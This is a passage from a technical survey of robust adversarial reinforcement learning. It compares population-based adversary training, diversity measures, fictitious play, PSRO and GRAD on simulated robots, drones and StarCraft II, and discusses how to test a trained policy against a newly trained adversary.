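Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the distances in the first theorem and the constants in the second are hard to estimate, so they let the adversaries learn instead of fixing them in advance. Learning probably makes a near-worst adversary much easier to find, but it also means that neither theorem applies. The adversaries all train against the same agent, so they aren't independent draws, and the worst adversary changes whenever the agent does. Evidence that ten adversaries are enough therefore has to come from the experiments.

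### How many of the worst?

Dong and colleagues don't vary k, but Hsu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *REFORMA*, do so for a simulated quadcopter that has to hover. Their adversaries use the blended action of Tessler and colleagues with a strength of 0.01, so only 1% of each velocity command comes from the adversary. That is still enough for a learned adversary to cut the score of an agent trained without one from 0.90 to 0.19. This table gives the scores of agents trained with different populations against a newly trained adversary of the same strength:

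| Number of adversaries | Worst 10% | Worst 30% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

With ten or twenty adversaries, training on the worst 30% gave the best result, and the same was true in tests with no disturbance and with random noise. Training on the worst 10% of ten adversaries, which means only the single worst one, scored 0.27, slightly below the 0.30 from ordinary training with one adversary. All the populations of five also scored below 0.30, so adding adversaries doesn't guarantee an improvement.

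The differences between neighboring settings are small, and Hsu and colleagues omit the standard deviations. In their main comparison, which covers three adversary strengths, the standard deviation for worst-k training was 0.28 on this task. The table also stops at 50%, so it doesn't include uniform averaging.

Hsu and colleagues chose ten adversaries and the worst 30% based on the hovering results in this table. They then used the same task to compare worst-k training with single-adversary training. The score for worst-k training was therefore the best of nine results, which makes its lead of 0.38 to 0.30 less convincing. A second task, flying through a gate, provides better evidence because they hadn't used it to choose these settings. On that task, worst-k training scored 0.34 and single-adversary training scored 0.20.

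### Varying the strength of the adversaries

Choosing k determines which adversaries the agent faces, but their strength normally stays the same throughout training. REFORMA keeps the worst-k scheme but varies the strength, drawing a value between 0 and 0.012 for each episode. With a fixed strength, the agent has to settle on one compromise between caution and performance. With varied strength, it can be cautious only when necessary, if it can recognize how strong the current disturbance is.

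To make this possible, a second network compares the agent's commands over the last 300 time steps with the blended commands the drone received. It condenses both, together with the drone's movements, into eight numbers that become part of the agent's input. Hsu and colleagues train this network in simulation to match a summary made with access to the drone's true physical properties.

In testing, the agents faced newly trained adversaries at strengths of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015. On average, REFORMA scored 0.49 when hovering and 0.39 when flying through the gate, compared with 0.40 and 0.29 for worst-k training at a fixed strength. It also scored higher at 0.015, which is above its training range. The two methods were about equal against random noise and random commands.

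Some of the gain came from varying the strength rather than recognizing it, because a version without access to the blended commands still did better than worst-k training at a fixed strength, although it did worse than the full method. These commands might be hard to obtain outside a simulator. A real gust moves the drone without changing its commands, so the agent would have to infer the disturbance from the drone's movement alone.

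### Weights without a cutoff

Worst-k training has an abrupt cutoff. With k = 3, the third most harmful adversary counts fully and the fourth not at all, even if the difference between them is smaller than the error in the estimates. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a smoother rule. They apply it to a set of simulators with different physical properties, not to learned adversaries, but the same formula could weight a population. If hᵢ is the agent's estimated future reward in simulator i and ρᵢ is that simulator's original weight, its new weight is proportional to

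ρᵢ exp(−β hᵢ)

When β is zero, the weights keep their original values. As β grows, more weight moves to the simulators where the agent does worst. The designer limits how far the weights can move, and the program finds the β that just reaches this limit.

For the fast agent in the invented example, with equal original weights and β at 0.001, adversary A would get about 64% of the weight, B 29%, and C and D 4% each. Training on the worst two would give A and B 50% each and C and D none.

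Kim and Sreenath tested their method on a simulated drone carrying a hanging load along a set path. With a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances than in training, the load strayed from the path by 9.4 cm, compared with 13.9 cm for *EPOpt* and 15.2 cm for a single adversary. These figures exclude flights that crashed. No flights crashed with their method, but 16% did with EPOpt and 25% with a single adversary. Under training conditions, the load strayed by 7.6 cm with their method, 7.5 cm with ordinary PPO and 9.1 cm with EPOpt. EPOpt's larger error is what one would expect if training on only the worst episodes makes an agent too cautious.

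The full method also makes the agent's estimates of future reward more pessimistic, so the drone results don't isolate the effect of the weights. Kim and Sreenath did separate the two parts on Walker2d. Removing the weights made little difference while mass, friction and other properties stayed within 10% of normal, but the agent trained without them coped less well with larger changes.

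## Do the adversaries behave differently, and can they be made to?

Weighting changes how often the agent meets each adversary, but it can't add a disturbance that none of them produces. For example, if every adversary in a population produces a north wind, reweighting them won't prepare the agent for a south wind.

A population that covers both directions can also fail if too many of its members are alike. In the wind game, careful walking is still the best response to two north winds and one south wind. If a fourth adversary also blows from the north, bracing north becomes the best response because it earns 7.5 on average, compared with 7 for careful walking. The agent's reward in a south wind then drops from 7 to 0, so the extra adversary makes the agent less robust.

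Larger populations don't fix this quickly. Suppose each adversary settles on a direction by an independent coin toss. The chance that careful walking ends up as the best response is 75% with three adversaries, 37.5% with four, 62.5% with five and only 77% with eleven. Training on only the most harmful adversaries has a similar problem, because if the top three of ten are near copies, the agent is effectively training against one.

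### What RAP leaves to chance

During training, the adversaries' directions aren't independent, because they all react to the same agent. RAP relies on this reaction to spread the adversaries out. According to the RAP paper, random starting weights and noisy updates provided enough diversity for its purposes.

The adversaries aren't guaranteed to spread out, however. An adversary learns by small adjustments, so to switch from a north wind to a south wind it may have to pass through calm air. If the agent copes better with calm air than with a north wind, the adversary would have to become less effective before it could improve, and its training may never reach the south wind.

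The evidence that RAP's adversaries are diverse enough is that the agents became more robust. The RAP paper doesn't measure how differently the adversaries behave. Its swap test can't show this either, because three copies of a moderately harmful adversary could produce the same average as three very different ones. But the developers have released their trained policies, so other researchers could compare the adversaries directly.

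### Measuring the difference between adversaries

The simplest comparison gives two adversaries the same states and measures the distance between their pushes. For adversaries that choose among actions at random, a common measure is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. It averages the adversaries' action probabilities, then calculates how far each adversary is from that average:

JSD = (1/n) Σⱼ KL(vⱼ ‖ v̄)

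Here vⱼ is adversary j's distribution over actions, v̄ is the average distribution, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero if all the adversaries act alike and ln n if no two ever choose the same action.

This measure can be misleading in several ways. Two adversaries may push in opposite directions when it hardly matters, then make the same push at the moment that topples the robot. The divergence also stops growing once the distributions no longer overlap. Bell curves centered on 0.9 and 0.3, with a spread of 0.1, score almost the same as curves centered on 0.9 and −0.9, although both winds in the first pair blow from the north. Nor is the divergence very sensitive to an unbalanced population. A population of three north winds and one south wind trains the agent to brace north, yet it scores 0.56,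 which is 81% of the maximum for two winds (0.69, from an even split).

Another approach is to compare the states the robot passes through. This ignores pushes that have no effect, but the states depend on the agent as well as the adversary. An agent that resists both winds perfectly walks the same straight line in each, so the two adversaries look identical. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty with adversarial problems, where neither side's behavior is independent of its opponent.

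Someone also has to choose which features of the states matter, unless a network learns them. A 2024 method by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, summarized by the research news service AlphaGalileo, trains a network to compress an attacked team's episodes into short codes. It uses these codes to distinguish between attackers that tamper with messages between teammates.

A third possibility is to run each adversary against a range of agents and compare the rewards. For example, three agents that brace north, brace south and walk carefully earn 10, 0 and 7 respectively in a north wind, and 0, 10 and 7 in a south wind. The average reward is the same in both winds, but the pattern is different. This comparison is the most relevant to robustness, because it shows whether an agent that can handle one adversary can also handle another.

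The test only works if the agents vary, since three careful walkers would earn 7 in both winds. It also needs extra episodes. Testing ten adversaries against ten agents for 20 episodes each takes 2,000 episodes, or up to 2 million time steps on the Hopper. That is about 3% of the experience in one of RAP's training runs. Repeating the test after each of the 700 rounds would take 20 times as much experience as the training.

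### Pushing networks apart

Active Domain Randomization (Mehta et al., 2019) keeps its adversaries different by training them with *Stein variational policy gradient*. Each update moves an adversary's network towards higher reward, using its own experience and that of networks with similar weights, while also pushing its weights away from theirs.

The weakness of this method is that two adversaries can have very different weights and still make identical choices. For example, reordering a network's hidden neurons and moving their connections with them changes the weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same.

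These adversaries choose simulator settings, and their goal also differs from that of RAP's adversaries. The discriminator rewards them for settings that make the robot's behavior easy to distinguish from its behavior in the normal simulator, but a noticeable change isn't always harmful. RAP's experiments don't include the method, so they don't show whether pushing the networks apart would have made the agents more robust.

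### Evolving attackers against a team

The most detailed test of deliberately diverse adversaries uses the video game StarCraft II. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROMANCE, a method that trains teams of units to win small battles while an attacker interferes with their actions.

At each time step, the attacker picks one unit or leaves the team alone. If it picks a unit, the program forces that unit to take the action its own network rates lowest. The attacker can do this at most four to eight times per battle, depending on the map, so it must learn which unit to attack and when. A penalty discourages it from using up its attacks at the start.

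ROMANCE borrows from *quality-diversity* algorithms, which search for solutions that are both good and different from one another. It keeps an archive of attackers and works in generations:

1. The program selects several attackers from the archive, favoring those that do the most damage to the current team.
2. It trains them to do more damage and to differ more from one another.
3. It compares each updated attacker with the most similar one in the archive. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the new attacker joins the archive. Otherwise, the program keeps one of the two at random.

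The team's own training alternates with that of the selected attackers. In the second step, the program minimizes

(1/n) Σⱼ L(φⱼ) − α D

where L(φⱼ) is the ordinary training loss for attacker j, D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attackers, and α sets how much diversity counts. The program calculates D only in states where at least one of the attackers chose to attack. This partly avoids counting differences that don't matter, because an attacker with few attacks should save them for important moments.

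Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE to training with no attacks, training with random attacks, RARL (which uses a single adversary), and RAP. They trained each method from five seeds on six maps. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over the maps.

| Training method | No attack | Random attacks | New ROMANCE attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| Random attacks | 96 | 76 | 53 |
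| One adversary (RARL) | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| RAP | 94 | 80 | 70 |
| ROMANCE | 96 | 83 | 83 |

ROMANCE's 13-point lead over RAP in the last column comes from a test that favors ROMANCE. Neither method's teams had encountered these attackers in training, but separate runs of ROMANCE produced them, so they probably resemble the ones ROMANCE's teams trained against. The lead was statistically significant on four of the six maps. Under random attacks, which neither method trained on, the lead was three points and was significant on only one map.

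The table also provides independent evidence for RAP. Against the new attackers, RAP beat single-adversary training on five of the six maps and lost on the other, 84.0% to 86.1%. It also did better than training with random attacks, a comparison missing from RAP's own robot experiments. Training against learned attackers therefore seems to help more than training against random ones, at least in this game.

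RAP's advantage over the single-adversary method disappeared when attacks became more frequent. On one map, Yuan and colleagues trained teams with eight attacks per battle and tested them with six to 14. With six attacks, RAP won 82% of battles and the single-adversary method won 73%. With 14, RAP won 14% and the single-adversary method won 19%, a difference well within the variation between runs. ROMANCE won 90% with six attacks and 42% with 14.

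### Did diversity cause the improvement?

Yuan and colleagues interpret ROMANCE's lead over RAP as proof that a population needs to be diverse. They also used t-SNE to plot the attackers' behavior in two dimensions. Attackers from a population diversified only by random starting weights clustered in a few areas, while ROMANCE's attackers spread widely. This is the most direct evidence that random starting weights may not be enough to produce diverse behavior, but it comes from a single plot, and t-SNE can distort distances and cluster sizes.

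The randomly initialized attackers were also weaker, so ROMANCE's teams may have become more robust because their opponents were stronger. ROMANCE differs from RAP in other ways, including its archive, its preference for harmful attackers and its penalty on early attacks. Any of these could account for part of the lead.

To isolate the effect of diversity, Yuan and colleagues varied α on one map. Teams did worse when α was 0 or 0.01, which all but removes the reward for being different, and the larger values they tried gave results similar to one another. That supports a causal role for diversity. But they don't report how diverse or strong the attackers were at each setting, so the diversity reward might have worked by helping attackers find more harmful strategies. The archive also apparently kept filtering out near copies when α was 0. If so, the experiment tests only the reward and may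 understate the effect of diversity as a whole.

A cleaner experiment would keep the adversaries' strength fixed. Researchers could train many disturbance adversaries against one agent, freeze them, and select two groups of three that do equal damage to that agent, one made up of near copies and the other of adversaries that behave differently from each other. They could then train a new agent against each group, with the same amount of experience, and test both agents against fresh adversaries. A large gap in their performance would be good evidence that diversity itself matters.

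Later work on robust teams still uses these methods as baselines. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes RARL, RAP and ROMANCE, all implemented with ROMANCE's code. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes ROMANCE. Comparing complete methods can show which one works best, but not how much of the difference is due to diversity.

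### Randomness in a single adversary

Zhou and colleagues look for variety in one adversary instead of a population. Their adversary has two parts. The first, called the director, selects how the team's actions should change. It is rewarded for lowering the team's reward and for high *entropy*, which means spreading its choices over many options. The second part alters what the team observes so that the team's own policy produces those changes.

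They prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum in their setting, and report that the method outperforms earlier ones on StarCraft II and driving tasks. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the entropy reward.

High entropy also differs from a mixed strategy. Maximum-entropy methods usually reward randomness at every step, which gives the agent no practice against a strong wind that lasts the whole episode. Randomness at each step may be more useful in StarCraft II, where one bad action can permanently lose a unit, than on a robot that can recover from a brief push.

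### Newer ways to build a varied population

Anne and colleagues build on an algorithm that evolves both sides of a contest. In each generation, it holds a set of opponents fixed and searches for many different ways to beat each one. It then selects some of these solutions as the fixed opponents for the other side. The original version selects solutions that looked different in play, even though they had faced different opponents.

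The new version first runs a tournament in which every solution plays every current opponent. One way to select solutions is to rank the opponents for each solution by how well it does against them, group solutions with similar rankings, and keep the best from each group. The agents would usually rank in the same order against a strong and a weak north wind, so the program would group the two winds and keep only the stronger. Another way is to prefer a solution if no other does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

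Anne and colleagues report that using a tournament produced better and more varied solutions than the original method, but it takes many extra matches. With ten opponents and ten solutions saved for each, the tournament has 1,000 matches, and the next generation reuses only 100 of them. They tested the method on Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a game with several pursuers and evaders, but not on disturbance adversaries. They also want a collection of strategies for both sides, whereas a robot needs one robust controller.

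Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a varied population without an archive or a tournament. Their method, RePPO, starts from a score for the population as a whole:

S = Σᵢ fᵢ − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ √(fᵢ fⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

Here fᵢ is the quality of policy i, bᵢ is a list of numbers describing its behavior, and ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be to count as different. The second sum runs over every pair and subtracts a penalty for similar behavior. Two policies of quality 10 together score 20 if they behave very differently but 10 if they behave identically, so adding a copy of a policy doesn't raise the score.

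This score penalizes an unbalanced population much more heavily than the Jensen-Shannon divergence does. If each wind has quality 1 and the two directions are far apart, an even split of four adversaries scores 2, three north winds and one south wind score 1, and four north winds score −2.

Hedayatian and colleagues show that each policy can improve the score with ordinary policy-gradient updates if its reward includes a bonus for moving away from similar policies. Optimizing the exact score sometimes makes a policy worse at its task in order to make it different, which made training extremely unstable. RePPO therefore always gives the task reward its full weight and limits the size of the bonus.

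RAP already trains its adversaries with PPO, so a designer could add a similar bonus to their rewards. RePPO's published tests cover robot control, Atari games and language models, but not disturbance adversaries. The designer would also have to choose the numbers that describe an adversary's behavior. RePPO uses averages over an episode, which can hide important differences. For example, if the only number were the average push, an adversary that pushes south for half the episode and equally hard north for the other half would look the same as one that never pushes.

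## What is gained by keeping old adversaries?

Old copies of an adversary can add variety to training. In the wind game, when the adversary switches from a north wind to a south wind, the agent stops practicing against north winds and learns to brace against south winds. If the training program saves a copy of the adversary before the switch, it can keep mixing north winds into the agent's episodes. A population can therefore consist of copies of one adversary saved at different stages of training, rather than several adversaries that learn side by side, as they do in RAP.

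### Playing against the record

The idea of keeping old adversaries is older than reinforcement learning. In 1951, George W. Brown proposed *fictitious play*, a procedure for solving zero-sum games in which each player records the opponent's past choices and plays the best response to them, as if the opponent were picking from that record at random. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that this leads to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with finitely many choices. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the modern version differs from Brown's in the order in which players update their beliefs.

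Suppose the wind game starts with a north wind and an agent that braces north. In the second round, the adversary switches to a south wind, and the agent braces north again. The agent's record now holds one wind of each kind, so the agent starts walking carefully. In the adversary's record, the agent has still braced north more often than south, so the adversary keeps choosing the south wind. Once south winds make up more than 70% of the agent's record, the agent braces south, and after a few rounds of this the adversary switches back to a north wind. The cycle never quite stops, but it slows down because each new round changes a longer record by less. Over time, the agent walks carefully in nearly all the rounds.

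Evolutionary algorithms can cycle in a similar way. In competitive coevolution, two populations evolve by competing against each other, and an old strategy can succeed again once the other population has lost its defense against it. Rosin and Belew (1997) introduced the *hall of fame*, which saves good individuals from earlier generations so that new individuals also compete against them. They tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, along with a technique for selecting a strong and diverse set of opponents.

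### How far back should the opponents go?

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to simulated robots that wrestle, race and play football. When two robots always trained against each other's latest version, one often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

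They then trained agents in a sumo game under four rules for how old their opponents could be, and had the agents play each other. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining games were draws.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest 20% of versions | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
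| Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All versions | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the lowest win rate on both robots, but the best rule for choosing opponents depended on the robot. For the humanoid, adding the older half of the history reduced the win rate from 63% to 35%, almost as low as training against the latest version alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it, while an untrained four-legged ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring.

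In one test, a humanoid trained for sumo faced gusts of wind, which resemble a disturbance adversary and which it had never experienced. It stayed up for an average of 372 steps in the weakest gusts, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. In the strongest gusts, the averages were 123 and 95 steps. This is a weak test of whether storing old opponents helps, because sumo trains a robot to resist being knocked over and walking doesn't.

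Training against old opponents doesn't make an agent safe from new ones either. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker to beat a runner that had trained against randomly chosen earlier blockers.

### An average adversary for a simulated car

Saving many adversary networks takes storage. Neural fictitious self-play instead trains a second network to imitate the adversary's past actions, so it needs only that network and a fixed-size sample of the actions. The agent learns a best response to the second network, which serves as an average of the adversary's history. Schott and colleagues call this a self-mixture, to distinguish it from a mixture over a population of separate adversaries.

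*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) tested the method on a simulated car that keeps to its lane or changes lanes on an empty road. The adversary could alter the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. Each side had an average network and trained against the other's.

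Ma and colleagues also changed the adversary's reward. In a zero-sum game, the adversary almost always used the largest disturbance allowed, which made it predictable and sometimes too strong for the car to learn from. They modified the game to give it a bonus for each disturbance below the limit. They trained one controller without an adversary and four with one, using RARL and fictitious self-play, each with and without the bonus. They tested each controller over 500 drives.

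Fictitious self-play with the bonus produced the best controller. When Ma and colleagues froze it and trained a new adversary against it, the car never left the road. When they limited how quickly the steering could change or altered the distance between the axles, it was safer than the ordinary controller but earned slightly less reward. Most of the other adversarially trained controllers, including the one trained by fictitious self-play without the bonus, did worse than the ordinary one on both safety and reward in these two tests. Averaging over old adversaries therefore wasn't enough on its own.

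Part of the reason may be that the average network was Gaussian, so it couldn't represent a mixed strategy. If the adversary had pushed left in half of its history and right in the other half, the network's pushes would mostly cancel out over a drive, like the gusts in the wind example. A collection of separate saved adversaries avoids this problem.

The batches were also small, at 400 per update compared with 4,000 for the ordinary controller. If these are time steps, each batch held only two full ten-second drives.

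### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play counts every past choice equally. *Double oracle*, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, instead works out how much each stored policy should count. It keeps a set of policies for each side and repeats four steps:

1. Fill in a table with the agent's reward for every pairing of a stored agent with a stored adversary.
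2. Solve this small game for an equilibrium, which gives a mixed strategy for each side.
3. Find each side's best response to the other side's mixture, searching all permitted policies and not only the stored ones.
4. Add the new best responses to the sets and start again. Stop when neither side can improve.

In the wind game, the procedure takes four rounds when it starts with a north wind and an agent that braces north. The gap in the last column is the most an agent could earn against the current winds, minus the least the current agents could earn against any wind. The gap is zero at an equilibrium.

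| Round | Mixture of stored agents | Mixture of stored winds | New policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brace north | North | South wind | 10 |
| 2 | Brace north | South | Brace south | 10 |
| 3 | Half brace north, half brace south | Half north, half south | Walk carefully | 2 |
| 4 | Walk carefully | Half north, half south | None | 0 |

In the third round, the stored north wind is still in the mixture when the south wind arrives, and careful walking is the best response to both together. An agent that trained only against the latest adversary would instead keep switching between the two braces.

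Solving for the weights also keeps near copies of an adversary from skewing training. If three north winds and one south wind are sampled equally, the agent learns to brace north. When the table includes all three ways of walking, the north winds' total share must be between 30% and 70% at equilibrium. For example, each north wind could get one sixth of the episodes and the south wind half.

Nobody can search every policy for a robot to find an exact best response, so *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate one. To train a new agent, the program draws a stored adversary from the mixture at the start of each episode and keeps that adversary's weights frozen. It trains a new adversary against the stored agents in the same way, then runs the new policies against the old ones to fill in the missing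 entries in the table.

Several other methods are special cases with different weights on the opponents. Putting all the weight on the newest stored opponent gives the cycle of best responses, and weighting all stored opponents equally gives fictitious play. Putting all the weight on an opponent that is still learning gives ordinary simultaneous training.

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every policy first, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three moves. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games need far fewer policies. They also warn that a best response to an equilibrium mixture may do badly in situations that the mixture never produces. They therefore guarantee every stored policy a small share of the episodes. With ten policies and 20% of the episodes reserved, each policy gets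 at least 2%.

PSRO takes a lot of computation because every round requires new training runs for both sides. Two recent papers, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026), propose ways to reduce the simulation it needs.

### GRAD and disturbances that change slowly

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies PSRO to robust control in a method called GRAD, for "game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense". GRAD follows the four steps above, with PPO as the learning algorithm, and returns a mixture over all the stored agents instead of a single one. In the wind game this mixture contains only the careful walker, but in general a robot would have to draw one of several controllers at the start of each run.

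Liang and colleagues were particularly interested in disturbances that change gradually. Most adversaries can push as hard as possible to the left at one step and to the right at the next, which real wind rarely does. If pₜ is the disturbance at step t, a *temporally coupled* adversary has to obey two limits:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε  and  ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

ε is the usual limit on the disturbance's size, and ε̄ limits how much the disturbance can change in one step. Liang and colleagues usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so in one dimension the adversary needs ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the second limit has no effect.

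In their experiments, adding the second limit often made the adversary more damaging. They suggest that a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes, and that the adversary finds good attacks more easily when it has fewer options. When they relaxed the second limit, attacks on one of the comparison agents became less harmful. A perfect adversary would do at least as much damage under a looser limit, because all its earlier attacks would still be allowed. The adversaries with more freedom must therefore have been poorly trained, and an agent that survives one of them may be less robust than it looks.

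### What GRAD was tested against

Liang and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and a humanoid. For their main tests, they froze each agent and trained new adversaries against it, both with and without the limit on change.

One kind of adversary altered the agent's observations but not the robot's actual state. It chose a direction in which to push the agent's decisions, then found a small change to the observations that would have this effect. One baseline, PA-ATLA-PPO, alternates between training an agent and training a single adversary of this kind. Liang and colleagues also ran a version of this baseline with a temporally coupled adversary. Another baseline, WocaR-PPO, trains an agent to do well on an estimate of its worst-case reward, without learning an adversary. Against temporally coupled attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest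 baseline's.

A second kind of attack added disturbances to the agent's actions, much as RAP's adversaries do. The baselines were WocaR-PPO and Tessler and colleagues' two methods, replacement and blending. On the humanoid, GRAD led by 17% against ordinary attacks and by 40% against temporally coupled ones. It also did better when random actions replaced up to 20% of the agent's own, a disturbance it hadn't trained on.

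A third kind of attack altered observations and actions together. GRAD beat all the baselines on all five robots, and by at least 10% when the attacks were temporally coupled.

Most of these results appear only as graphs, but Liang and colleagues give exact rewards for a variant of the observation attack in which the limit applies to the average disturbance over the past ten steps.

| Robot | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better baseline |
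|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2334 | 2256 | 2869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2137 | 2619 | 3134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3669 | 4228 | 4439 | 5% |
| Ant | 2689 | 3229 | 3617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1573 | 2017 | 2736 | 36% |

The standard deviations are between 178 and 332, so the lead on HalfCheetah is smaller than the typical variation between episodes. These figures don't measure variation between training runs. Liang and colleagues trained ten agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness. This is fairer than reporting the best agent, but it doesn't show how much the ten differed.

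GRAD was also compared with two versions of a method designed for inaccurate simulators, on robots whose physical properties had been changed. With a stiffer leg joint on the Hopper, GRAD scored 2692 and the better of the two versions scored 2359. With a weaker motor on the HalfCheetah, the scores were 1369 and 1143. With a stiffer foot joint on Walker2d, GRAD led by only 75 points, well within the variation in scores.

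These results are strong, but they don't show that storing adversaries was the cause. GRAD trained for 10 million time steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on the Ant and the humanoid, while the PA-ATLA baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on task difficulty. None of the baselines trained against a population, so the experiments can't separate the effect of solving for the mixture from the effect of having several adversaries. Training RAP against the same temporally coupled adversaries for the same number of time steps could separate them.

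### What the convergence proof covers

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed maximum length, there are finitely many actions, and every newly trained policy is close to a true best response. Suppose the designer will accept a gap of up to δ. If each new policy's reward is within δ/4 of the best possible and the measured gap is below δ/2, the true gap is below δ, because the two training errors add at most δ/2.

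The rest of the proof is a counting argument. In every round before the gap is small enough, at least one side adds a policy it didn't already have. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must end.

However, the number of policies can be enormous. Two actions and 20 possible situations already allow more than a million. The number is finite only if there are finitely many situations and actions, but the robots in the experiments have continuous states and actions. PPO also doesn't guarantee a policy close to the best response. The proof gives a reason to use the procedure, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained agents were near an equilibrium.

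### Stored adversaries or jointly trained ones?

A frozen population is easier for the agent to learn against. As with RARL's frozen adversary, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train against it while the adversaries and their weights stay the same. RAP's adversaries all change after every batch, so the agent always learns from data about slightly older versions of them.

Freezing also protects against forgetting. If all of RAP's adversaries drift towards south winds, the policy stops training against north winds until an adversary produces them again. Worst-k training may also provide some of this protection, because it leaves the milder adversaries unchanged.

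The disadvantage is that frozen adversaries become less effective as the agent improves. An adversary learns to exploit the agent it trained against, and a better agent may rarely enter the states where those attacks worked. Schott and colleagues warn that the adversary may then behave unpredictably, because it has never trained in the states it now encounters. If the agent can already handle 90 out of 100 stored adversaries, sampling all 100 equally devotes most of the training to disturbances from which it learns little.

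Deleting harmless adversaries is risky, because an adversary may be harmless only while the agent keeps practicing against it. A better approach is to keep it, sample it rarely and retest it occasionally, so that its sampling weight can rise if the agent forgets how to handle it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) can do something similar, because the method recalculates the mixture of policies whenever it adds new ones.

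A training program can also combine the two approaches. Bansal and colleagues trained three sumo wrestlers together and drew each one's opponents from the current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from this pool clearly beat the best of three humanoids trained only against their own past versions. For the ant there was little difference, which they attribute to a lack of variety between training runs.

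## Does a population-trained policy withstand a new adversary trained to defeat it?

A policy that withstands every adversary in its training population may still have a weakness that none of them found. The direct way to look for one is to freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it under the same disturbance limit.

Training a new adversary against the finished policy is a harder test than those originally used for RAP, because neither a change in friction nor an adversary trained against other agents is optimized to exploit this policy's weaknesses. In the wind game, an agent that braces north earns 10 and passes the swap test if the adversary from another training run also happens to blow from the north. A new adversary trained against that agent can learn that a south wind cuts the reward to 0. An agent that walks carefully earns 7 whatever the new adversary learns.

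### How to run the test

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train a new opponent against an agent to estimate the agent's *exploitability*, how far its reward against a best response falls below the reward an equilibrium policy guarantees. In the wind game, an equilibrium policy guarantees 7 and an agent that braces north can earn as little as 0, so that agent's exploitability is 7.

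A learned adversary ν̂ is only an approximate best response. With J(π, ν) again standing for agent π's expected reward against adversary ν,

min over ν:  J(π, ν)  ≤  J(π, ν̂)

The test can therefore prove that an agent is weak, but passing it doesn't prove that the agent is robust, because a badly trained adversary makes the agent look better than it is.

Timbers and colleagues measured this error on simple poker players whose exact weaknesses are known. Against a player that always calls, their learned attacker found 69% of the possible gain, while an older attacker with built-in poker rules found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% and the older one 65%. Testing with only one of these attackers would have missed about a third of the possible gain against one of the players.

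The same thing happens on simulated robots, as *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* shows with attackers that alter the agent's observations. On Walker2d, agents trained with PA-ATLA scored no lower than 4701 against one type of learned attacker, but as low as 1624 against another. The mean and median can also mislead. In a comparison of five agents, both ranked an agent with catastrophic failures first, even though another agent had none against any of 432 attackers. The paper recommends reporting the lowest reward, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers.

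A sound version of the test has four steps:

1. Train several agents with each method, from different seeds, and freeze them.
2. Train several new adversaries against each agent, varying both the seed and the hyperparameters. Give every agent the same number of adversaries, the same range of settings and the same number of time steps, because a longer search tends to find a lower reward.
3. Save copies of each adversary during training and keep the most harmful one, since further training sometimes makes an adversary worse.
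4. Run the most harmful adversaries again on new episodes and report the lowest average reward. Without the second run, part of a low score may be bad luck.

The most harmful settings differ from one agent to another, so a thorough search has to cover many of them, which takes a lot of compute. The observation-attack study needed about 8,300 CPU-hours per robot to test six training methods.

### Laser tag and Simple Push

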